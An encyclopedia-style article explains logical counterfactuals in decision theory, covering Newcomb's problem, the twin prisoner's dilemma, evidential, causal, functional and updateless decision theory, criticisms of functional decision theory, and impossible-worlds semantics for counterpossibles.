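# Logical Counterfactuals in Decision Theory and Their Representation as Changes in an Agent's Knowledge

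## Newcomb's problem and the question of what would happen if you chose otherwise

A logical counterfactual is a supposition that a logically or mathematically fixed fact were different, such as that 7 had a divisor other than 1 and itself, or that a computer program gave a different output for some input than it actually does. These suppositions matter in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, because an agent choosing between two acts compares what would happen if it took each, yet it will take only one. If the agent is a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, then asking about the other act means asking about an output the program cannot give. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that question means.

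Much of the disagreement centers on a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A player faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the closed box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. Nothing the player does now will change the contents, and the player knows all of this.

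| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that in each column of the table, the lower figure is $1,000 more than the one above it. The argument for taking one box is that almost everyone who does so leaves with $1 million, while almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

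### Two readings of "if I took both boxes"

Both camps agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* ranges over the outcomes, and U(o) is the value of outcome *o* to the agent. The camps disagree about how to interpret the word "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads P(o if a) as the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is P(o and a) divided by P(a). The agent asks how good the world probably is, given the news that it performed the act. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, and that dollars measure utility. Then:

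EU(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) reads the "if" as a claim about what the act would bring about. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter that an agent should use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would happen", in place of the conditional probability. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a theory of choice on conditionals of this kind. The predictor filled or did not fill the box before the player chose, so the act makes no difference to the probability that the box is full. Call that probability *p*:

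EU(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

EU(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is. Later versions of CDT drop the conditionals. In David Lewis's version, for instance, the agent averages over hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts. The arithmetic for Newcomb's problem stays the same.

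There is a similar difference in grammar between indicative and subjunctive conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates it with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is indicative, and it is true because somebody certainly shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is subjunctive, and it is false as far as anyone knows. To evaluate an indicative conditional, you add the supposition to your beliefs and adjust the others to fit. To evaluate a subjunctive one, you go back to the relevant moment, change as little as possible, and work out what would have followed. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT corresponds to supposing an act indicatively and CDT to supposing it subjunctively. A player who indicatively supposes taking both boxes concludes that the predictor probably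 foresaw it and that the closed box is probably empty, while a player who supposes it subjunctively keeps the contents of the closed box fixed and adds $1,000.

There are good reasons to want the subjunctive reading in ordinary choices. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. An observer who learned that she took the $1 would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But that guess is no guide to what she would get by taking the $1, which is $99 less than she would get by taking the $100.

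Two-boxers make the same point by imagining a friend who can see into the closed box. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would advise taking both, so the player may as well do so without asking. Two-boxers also argue that one-boxing doesn't cause one-boxers' greater wealth, just as buying a more expensive ticket doesn't make business-class passengers richer than those in economy. Some causal decision theorists grant that a person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that they still consider the act of one-boxing irrational when the time comes to choose.

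One-boxers find the friend's advice irrelevant, and their case looks strongest when the predictor never errs, because two of the four outcomes in the table then never occur. A player who reasons "if the box is full, I could have $1,001,000" is counting on one of those two outcomes. The causal decision theorist Howard Sobel replied that certainty about the forecast changes nothing, since the one-boxer still would have done better by taking both boxes. The whole dispute depends on how to interpret that "would have", which becomes much harder once the agent's choice is the output of a program.

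### When the agent is a program

Let A be a program and x an input that describes Newcomb's problem. A(x) = 1 means the program outputs "one-box", and A(x) = 2 means it outputs "two-box". Topper (2020) argues in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that any good decision procedure should be deterministic, even if the world involves chance. If the best policy is to toss a coin, the procedure will output "toss a coin" every time.

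Suppose that A(x) = 2. Anyone with the source code and enough time can confirm this by tracing the steps. Like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, the sum that Yudkowsky and Soares use for comparison, it is true in every possible world. The result of that program on that input is 2 whichever computer runs it, and even if none does, so "A(x) = 1" is inconsistent with the code.

A program that chooses by comparing its options must still evaluate both one-boxing and two-boxing. To evaluate one-boxing, it has to work out what follows from A(x) = 1. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask how to construct an environment in which a deterministic part does something that it doesn't actually do. They add that there is not yet a satisfactory theory of this.

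Classical logic does not help here, because a contradiction implies every sentence, a rule logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose that A(x) = 1. Then either A(x) = 1 or the closed box holds a million, because an "or" sentence is true whenever either half is. But we can prove from the code that A(x) is not 1, so the second half must be true, and the closed box holds a million. The same steps prove that the closed box is empty. Arithmetic gives the result faster. If A(x) is both 1 and 2, then 1 = 2, so 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by a million makes $0 equal to $1,000,000. An agent that ranks its acts by what it can derive from them would find that the act it will not take earns every possible sum at once.

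The trouble remains if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. If the agent is certain that A(x) = 2, then A(x) = 1 has probability zero, and computing the conditional probability that EDT needs requires dividing by zero. Subjunctive conditionals also fail when the antecedent is about the program's output. On Stalnaker's account, such a conditional is true if its consequent holds in the nearest world where its antecedent holds, or if there is no such world. If a program one-boxes, there is no possible world where it outputs "two-box". So "if it had output 'two-box', the box would have been full" is true, and so is the same conditional with "empty" in place of "full". An agent that knows its output gives each a probability of 1. Stalnaker's formula then gives two-boxing a value of $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than any entry in the table.

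A causal decision theorist can object that the program's output and the physical act are different things. If the program controls a robot arm, a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the machine and make the arm take one box even though A(x) = 2. This involves no contradiction, and CDT's supposition is similar. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links between its act and the act's causes, and sets the act directly.

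This keeps CDT consistent, but the supposition changes only what the arm does and not A(x), so it also doesn't change the result anywhere else that somebody has worked out A(x), including in the predictor's notes. One-boxers think this is where CDT goes wrong. Functional and updateless decision theory, two newer rivals to EDT and CDT, have the agent suppose a different output (or a different policy), which introduces the contradiction that CDT avoids.

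The same cosmic ray example shows why adding a little randomness does not fix EDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost sure to take a bad act and will take the best one only if radiation hits it. Every conditional probability is now well defined. But given the news that it took the best act, the agent should conclude that it is damaged, and it would pay a good deal to have itself reset. The agent has inferred what would have caused the act, but it wanted to know what the act was worth.

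All these difficulties arise when the agent knows its own output. An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of what it knows, and hence every logical truth. If such an agent is given its own source code and a description of Newcomb's problem, it immediately knows what it will do. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem of logical omniscience to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work. Standard probability theory makes the same idealisation, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

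Yudkowsky and Soares state EDT with a proviso that the agent ignores acts of probability zero. An agent that is certain it will two-box therefore has no alternative to compare with two-boxing, so it two-boxes regardless of the money. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is certain it will one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general observation that extreme enough starting beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything.

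### Impossible, or only unknown

No actual agent is logically omniscient. A program that is still deliberating has not finished computing its output, and until it finishes, it may be unable to tell which of the two sentences about A(x) is false.

Unsolved problems in mathematics put people in the same position. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Whether the conjecture is true or false, it could not have been otherwise. Mathematicians who have no proof either way can still correctly say that it might be true and might be false. They are using "might" for epistemic possibility, which covers whatever a person's knowledge leaves open. Metaphysical possibility concerns how things could have been, regardless of what anyone knows. Something can also be metaphysically possible without being epistemically possible. For example,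 someone standing in the rain knows that the day is not dry, though it could have been.

In these terms, A(x) = 1 is metaphysically impossible for the two-boxing program but epistemically possible for it until it has worked out its answer. Topper draws nearly this distinction when he calls the untaken option conceptually possible to the agent, though physically and logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the mathematical comparison. They observe that people reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, and conclude that the difficulty with logical counterfactuals must be technical and not philosophical. That seems too quick. The comparison shows that people can reason from a claim that may, unknown to them, be impossible, but not that they can reason from one they already know to be impossible, as some logical counterfactuals require.

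The false supposition might describe an impossible world, where A really does output something else and logic somehow survives, or it might describe an alternative that the agent's knowledge has not yet excluded. The second reading assumes less, since it needs no impossible world, and it fits the moment of deliberation well, but it runs into difficulty after the choice. Topper holds that "what will happen if I choose this?" and "what would have happened if I had chosen it?" are one question, since both ask what follows from the same false equation. But if the supposition is about the agent's knowledge, the agent has learned its output by the time of the second question, and the alternative is no longer open. People still ask the second question, and "The program two-boxed, but if it had one-boxed, the closed box would have been full" is ordinary English. Anyone who explains that sentence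 by ignorance has to say who is ignorant, and at what time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that someone outside a decision problem can replace one agent with another, but an agent inside the problem cannot do this for itself. It adds that calling counterfactuals the agent's own invention doesn't resolve the mystery. An agent's ignorance of its own output can leave another output possible without determining what else would change with it. A program that has not worked out A(x) may be equally unsure what the predictor wrote down, and it needs some reason to change the prediction too when it supposes a different output. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher when the supposed prediction changes with the output, while two-boxing yields $1,000 more when the prediction is held fixed.

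## Logical counterfactuals in functional and updateless decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), when an agent considers a different output, it also supposes a different prediction, because the predictor makes her forecast by computing the same function as the agent, and a function gives only one output for a given input. The agent therefore chooses as if it were setting the function's output wherever anyone computes it. This is easiest to see in a case without a predictor, where an agent faces a copy of itself.

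### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way. Each must cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

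The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects for the same reason she would take both boxes. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, so she will get $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects. She therefore cooperates.

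EDT also recommends cooperating, because cooperating would be good news about the twin. FDT recommends it because of a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will agree even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and their makers discovered arithmetic independently, so the relation requires neither a signal between the systems nor a common cause. A coincidental match does not establish subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

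Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down what the Paris calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had displayed something else. An FDT agent therefore considers everything its choice would cause, as well as anything that matches its choice for logical reasons.

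Soares and Fallenstein describe two programmers working on an agent that will play a game against a copy of itself. The first can edit only one of the copies, after the copying and before the game. She should make it defect, because her edit doesn't change the other copy. The second is writing the code that both copies will run, so she should make it cooperate. A CDT agent deliberates as if it were in the first programmer's position, and an FDT agent as if it were in the second's.

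Soares and Fallenstein would also cooperate with a twin who matches the agent's choice only 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and defecting is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. This calculation assumes that the match rate would stay at 90% whichever choice the agent made, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to justify that assumption.

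### Setting the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT's decision rule as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary facts and also the outputs of functions. There might be a variable for 6288 + 1048, for example, with most of its probability on 7336.
- G is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it, whether causally or logically.
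- x is what the agent has observed.
- A is the set of available acts, and a is one of them.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition that follows the bar.
- "argmax" means that the agent picks the act for which this expected value is highest.
- "do" is an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal reasoning. It sets one variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows outward to recompute everything downstream, and leaves the rest alone.

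The quotation marks distinguish a name from a value, as underlining does in Yudkowsky and Soares. The agent's model contains a variable for the output of the agent's own decision function, and the agent can manipulate that variable without knowing the actual output. This self-reference is harmless because Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

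In the same notation, CDT maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). A CDT agent sets its physical act and conditions on its observations. An FDT agent sets the output of its function and uses its observations only to identify the input whose output it sets. How the agent treats observations matters when a different output would have changed what it observed.

For Newcomb's problem, FDT's graph looks like this:

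```
function's output ---> act -------------------------+
        |                                           +---> winnings
        +-----------> prediction ---> closed box ---+
```

One more arrow, which the diagram omits, runs into the prediction from the 1% chance that the predictor errs. Suppose that an agent is nearly certain its function outputs "one-box" and wants to know what two-boxing would be worth. CDT and FDT set different nodes:

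| | What the agent expects | Act set to "two-box" (CDT) | Function's output set to "two-box" (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function's output | one-box | one-box | two-box |
| Act | one-box | two-box | two-box |
| Chance that the closed box is full | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Expected winnings | $990,000 | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the act removes the arrow into it, so the prediction doesn't change, whereas setting the function's output changes both the act and the prediction.

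FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but the do operator works even if the agent gives two-boxing a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an FDT agent can be almost sure that it will one-box, and hence 99% sure that the box is full, and still conclude that it would probably have found the box empty if it had two-boxed. So the supposition does not depend on the agent being unsure of its output. Reading the supposition as a claim about knowledge requires appealing to a state in which the agent knows less than it actually does.

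The new setting contradicts the function's definition, but nothing in the graph contradicts it, because the graph leaves out the definition and has no arrow leading into the function's output. If the agent added the steps of the calculation to its graph, it would have to decide which of them to override. Yudkowsky and Soares call the altered model a "hypothetical" and compare it to notes on scratch paper. They say it is a tool for evaluating acts, not a possible world that exists independently of anyone's mind. FDT therefore doesn't require impossible worlds to exist, but it does need a rule for constructing these hypotheticals.

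That rule can change which act FDT recommends. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and that the predictor looks only at eye color. The graph then has no arrow from the agent's function to the prediction, so a blue-eyed FDT agent two-boxes. Levinstein and Soares also state FDT without a graph, using what they call dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis contains one conditional for every act *a*, of the form "if my algorithm were to output *a* on this input, the world would be in state *s*". The agent divides its probability among these hypotheses. In each hypothesis, the conditionals about outputs that the algorithm does not give are logical counterfactuals.

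### Choosing a whole mapping

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2009. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code S and a string X that records all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output string Y. Running S would not help, because the question is what S should be. Dai therefore asks what would happen if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z. He treats the world as one or more programs that may call S, so the consequences of an output are how those programs would run.

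Dai's first version chooses an output for the input actually received. In a later correction, the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *f* is a mapping, *E* ranges over the possible histories of the programs, and U(E) is the value of a history. M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent implemented *f*. The theory is "updateless" because the agent uses its prior beliefs to find the best mapping, *f\**, before it learns anything from its input X. The agent then looks at X and returns *f\**(X).

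Newcomb's problem can be written as a short program. The program calls S on a description *x* of the problem, stores the answer as the forecast (with a 1% chance of reversing it), and fills the closed box if the forecast is "one-box". It then calls S on *x* again and pays out according to the answer. Under any mapping, both calls return the same answer, so the expected payouts are the same as FDT's. The twin prisoner's dilemma can be written as a program that calls S once for each player.

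In both of these problems every call uses the same input, so choosing an output works as well as choosing a mapping. The correction matters when copies receive different inputs. Suppose two copies of S receive the labels 1 and 2, each must choose A or B, and each earns $10 only if their choices differ. An agent that considers only its output for label 1 has to guess what its copy does with label 2, and the copy has to guess too. An agent that chooses a mapping can choose "A for 1, B for 2", and its copy will choose the same mapping because it runs the same code. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, but they present the simpler version because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

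UDT needs a logical counterfactual in M. S implements exactly one mapping, so for every other *f*, M(f, E) depends on how the programs would run if S did something it does not do. FDT represents the logical counterfactual by setting the function's output and by the arrows leading from it. FDT takes those arrows as given, while a UDT agent has to work out the dependence from the programs themselves. This is easy when a program calls S by name. But an actual predictor might use code that looks nothing like S, or might prove something general about how S behaves, and then M has to account for whether the forecast would change too. Dai left this to what he called the agent's mathematical intuition.

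An agent can choose policies without using logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless variant of CDT that selects the best policy but still assumes that its choice does not affect what someone concludes from an old copy of its source code. They treat logical counterfactuals as a separate idea in UDT, one that makes the choice cover every instance of the algorithm.

### What the authors leave open

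Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities as if that sentence held. For example, it could be used to calculate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They then concede that they don't know how to define this operator and use the graph instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, like FDT, takes its graph as given. But Pearl has explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, and they acknowledge that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. Soares and Fallenstein report the same difficulty for a graphical version of UDT. They don't know how to encode logical relations in a graph, or how a change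 at one node should spread to the others.

Levinstein and Soares say that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of similarity between algorithms. Few predictors run an exact copy of the agent, but the output of a decent approximation should still vary with the agent's, and FDT needs a rule for how much. Levinstein and Soares have no such rule and require only that the outputs of exact copies vary together. They argue that it is clear what depends on what in the problems they discuss. They also leave open the possibility that some reformulation of FDT might avoid logical counterfactuals.

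In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks these gaps are fatal as things stand. He calls FDT a "promissory note" and argues that without an account of the counterfactuals, its recommendations are indeterminate even in the cases that motivate it.

A defender can reply that the gap between FDT and CDT is smaller than it looks. A robot that plays many rounds against an exact simulation of itself will find that, whatever it tries, the simulation has done the same. Ordinary causal learning methods would probably lead the robot to conclude that its choice controls the simulation's, which is the arrow that FDT needs. But the robot would have found this arrow by mistaking a logical connection for a causal one, and the same mistake might not produce the right arrows in harder cases.

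### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill also argues that physical facts don't determine whether two systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that differs from an ordinary one only in its display, which shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. For 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum. If people in its country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notation.

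MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is correct. The same would hold for a predictor who simulates the agent, so FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation of her simulation and two-boxing under another.

The calculator example alone does not establish this. On either interpretation, the foreign calculator shows the ordinary calculator's result with the sign reversed. If the sum were 7337, the ordinary calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337. The interpretations differ in whether they describe the calculators as computing one function or two, but they have the same implications for how the displays would change together, which is all the agent needs to know.

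MacAskill expects the problem to return in any account of how one algorithm's output depends on another's. He also gives a harder case. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping matches its states to the algorithm's states. Many such mappings exist, so some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm. An FDT agent that supposed a different output would then also have to suppose a different economy, and it would choose boxes partly for their imagined effect on the economy.

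One way to block this is to restrict the mappings, for example by requiring them to hold for inputs that the process never received. This would exclude many accidental matches. MacAskill acknowledges research on when physical processes perform the same computation, but he says that on nearly all the accounts, each process still runs many algorithms at once. Defenders of FDT can add that anyone who thinks consciousness is a matter of performing the right computations also needs a fact about which computations a brain performs. Although this does not solve the problem, it gives other people a reason to work on it.

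A third reply is that subjunctive dependence need not be a physical fact. Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, already accept that reasonable agents may start from different probabilities. Subjunctive dependence could likewise belong to an agent's model of the world, which either includes an arrow to the prediction or does not. This removes the indeterminacy for any particular agent. But two agents with the same evidence could then disagree about whether to one-box without either being mistaken, and FDT's defenders usually make a stronger claim for one-boxing than that.

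### Supposing something mathematically false

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood at all. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes in this problem. That is an ordinary contingent claim, because such agents could exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor has forecast the output of the agent's actual function, so the agent would have to imagine everyone who predicts that function getting a different answer, which brings back the impossible supposition.

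This reply only partly succeeds against Schwarz. The agent could have been a different kind of agent, and a predictor who examined it would then have made a different forecast. The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder for Schwarz. If we suppose that one prisoner is the cooperative kind, her twin stays as she was unless we also suppose that the two are still alike. Even if a supposition is possible, it doesn't settle what else to change. Schwarz thinks that a CDT agent who considers one-boxing imagines a decision function that outputs "one-box", yet CDT still holds the contents of the box fixed.

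Schwarz also doubts that FDT can use impossible suppositions to compare acts. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, he argues, they are useless for comparing acts, because every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion).

MacAskill reaches a similar result by trying to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he pictures a world without atoms or anything of value, which doesn't help an agent choose a box.

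Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the agent only has to judge how a particular prediction would differ if its function had a different output, without picturing such a world, and that people are fairly good at such judgements. They compare this to expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. The history of that theorem gives some support to both sides. In the 1980s, Kenneth Ribet proved that a counterexample to Fermat would produce an elliptic curve lacking a property called modularity, which was a specific and informative consequence of a supposition that turned out to be impossible. But mathematicians then used this consequence as Schwarz describes. In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles proved that all curves of the relevant kind are modular, and the contradiction showed that there is no counterexample.

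Schwarz also worries that an agent's probabilities become incoherent when it supposes a false output. The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms entail that the supposition is false. Its revised degrees of belief therefore break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

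FDT's defenders can reply that the rule is too strict for any real reasoner. An agent that thinks 6288 + 1048 is probably 7336, but is not certain, already breaks it. Some theories of probability allow for agents that do not know every logical truth, but adopting one would still leave FDT without Joyce's theorem.

Schwarz's last worry is about what else changes when an agent supposes that FDT outputs A for problem P. Philosophers understand fairly well what it is to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but "FDT outputs A for problem P" is not about any particular time or place. If FDT actually outputs B for P and B′ for a different problem, P′, does the output for P′ stay the same when the agent supposes that FDT outputs A for P? If it doesn't, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

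FDT's graph can hold the agent's output on an unrelated problem fixed by giving each input its own node and drawing no arrow between the nodes. But a twin whose beliefs differ slightly from the agent's is also running FDT on a different input. If her node stays fixed as well, the agent has no reason to cooperate with her. FDT needs the supposition to change the near-twin's output but not the output on the unrelated problem, and the missing theory of similarity would have to distinguish the two cases. UDT avoids this question for the agent's own program, since each mapping specifies an output for every input, but the question remains for every other program that merely resembles the agent's.

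## Impossible worlds

Schwarz's explosion objection assumes that whoever supposes something false must accept everything that follows from it. Most philosophers who study counterfactuals instead consider what is true in the nearest possible world where the supposition holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Stalnaker and David Lewis developed this rule in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The original rule cannot help FDT, but some philosophers have extended it to impossible worlds.

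### The closest-world rule

Lewis pictured worlds in spheres around the actual one, with the most similar worlds nearest the center. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the rule, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if either of these conditions holds:

1. There is no accessible world where A is true. (A world is accessible if it is possible in the relevant sense.)
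2. Some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer than any accessible world where A is true and C is false.

"If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true by the second condition, because worlds where the match is struck in a room without oxygen are further away than worlds where it lights.

Counterpossibles fall under the first condition. There is no possible world where 6288 + 1048 equals 7337, so every conditional that begins "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337" is true, however it ends. If there are no worlds where A is true, then C is true at all of them, just as it is true that all the children of a childless person are doctors. Philosophers call such truths vacuous, and they call those who accept this result for every counterpossible vacuists.

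The statement "if my function output 'two-box', I would get $1,001,000" is therefore true for an FDT agent whose function outputs "one-box". So is "if my function output 'two-box', I would get nothing", even though two-boxing always pays at least $1,000.

When an agent knows that its output is "one-box", Stalnaker's formula gives two-boxing the impossible value of $1,002,000. One-boxing keeps its ordinary value of $990,000, so the agent should two-box. If the agent instead knows that its output is "two-box", the formula gives one-boxing a value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing a value of $11,000, so it should one-box. Whichever output the function gives, the calculation favors the other, so no function can satisfy FDT.

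### The case for informative counterpossibles

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle. This would mean constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, which is impossible. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, argues that if Hobbes had done it, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared. The opposite conditional, that they would have cared, seems false, but the closest-world rule makes both true. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2018) discusses a pair of this kind in reply to Timothy Williamson, a prominent vacuist. Williamson has a theoretical reason to resist such examples. He explains people's knowledge of what is possible through their ability to judge counterfactuals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this explanation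 relies on principles that require vacuism.

Nolan's better evidence comes from disputes within mathematics and logic. Set theorists have argued over the axiom of foundation, which rules out sets that contain themselves. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side believes something that could not be true. Yet both sides can agree that if the axiom were false, there would be a set of the kind it forbids, and 1 would still not equal 2.

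Schwarz models impossible suppositions on proofs by contradiction. Nolan accepts that everything follows from the false assumption in such a proof, and he thinks a good proof differs from a silly one because each of its steps is obviously valid. But his case does not rest on these proofs, so Schwarz's account of them could be correct even if it does not extend to every impossible supposition.

Nolan keeps the closest-world rule and adds impossible worlds to the spheres. His proposal has three main parts:

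- **Which worlds there are.** For every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true.
- **When a conditional is true.** "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true at a possible world *w* if and only if either no sphere around *w* contains a world where A is true, or some sphere contains such a world and "A ⊃ C" is true throughout that sphere. ("A ⊃ C" is the material conditional, which in classical logic is false only when A is true and C is false.)
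- **The Strangeness of Impossibility Condition.** Any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. Nolan offers this as a conjecture about how people judge similarity, and he suspects that it has exceptions.

Possible worlds still obey classical logic, and an argument is valid if it preserves truth at all of them. At an impossible world, a sentence can be true, false, both or neither, and "P and Q" can be true when P is not. There is an impossible world where every sentence is true, but it is extremely far from the actual world. Worlds where Hobbes secretly succeeds and little else changes are much closer, so it is true that the children would have been indifferent if he had secretly succeeded, and false that they would have cared.

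Many philosophers treat a possible world as a set of sentences describing how things might be. An impossible world can likewise be treated as an inconsistent set of sentences, which is no stranger an object than a consistent one. Accepting impossible worlds therefore doesn't require believing in a place where contradictions occur.

In *On Counterpossibles*, Bjerring first examines impossible worlds that are maximal, meaning that for every sentence, they contain that sentence or its negation. He proves that any maximal set of sentences that violates classical logic contains a blatant inconsistency involving "not" or "and", such as P together with not-P, or "P and Q" together with not-P.

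This causes trouble for suppositions about other logics. Intuitionistic logic rejects the law that every sentence is either true or has a true negation, but it allows no contradictions and keeps the usual rules for "and", so if "P and Q" is true, P and Q are both true. Suppose that a single maximal impossible world is the closest one where intuitionistic logic is correct. That world also contains one of Bjerring's blatant inconsistencies, so the semantics wrongly implies that the inconsistency would hold if intuitionistic logic were correct. If several worlds tie for closest, the semantics no longer implies any particular inconsistency, but it also fails to rule out the ones that intuitionistic logic forbids.

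Bjerring instead sorts worlds by their logic. Each logic L has a space of worlds, and each world is a set of sentences that includes everything its members imply in L. He keeps Nolan's condition that possible worlds are closer than impossible ones and adds a Relative Closeness Condition, which says that if an antecedent presupposes that L is correct, worlds in L's space are closer than worlds in any other non-classical space. It follows that if C is a consequence of A in L, and A presupposes that L is correct, then C would be the case if A were. Bjerring presents this as a sketch and leaves most other judgements of closeness to intuition and context.

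### What a choice needs from closeness

An agent that supposes A(x) = 2 is not supposing that some other logic is correct, so Bjerring's new condition does not apply. Nolan's condition does not help either, because no possible world is available and the agent has to choose among impossible ones. Imagine a predictor who never errs. She ran A on x, got 1, and filled the closed box. At least two worlds are candidates for the closest one where A(x) = 2:

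| | Past kept fixed | Prediction changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A(x) | 2 | 2 |
| Result of the predictor's run of A on x | 1 | 2 |
| Closed box | full | empty |
| Winnings from two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

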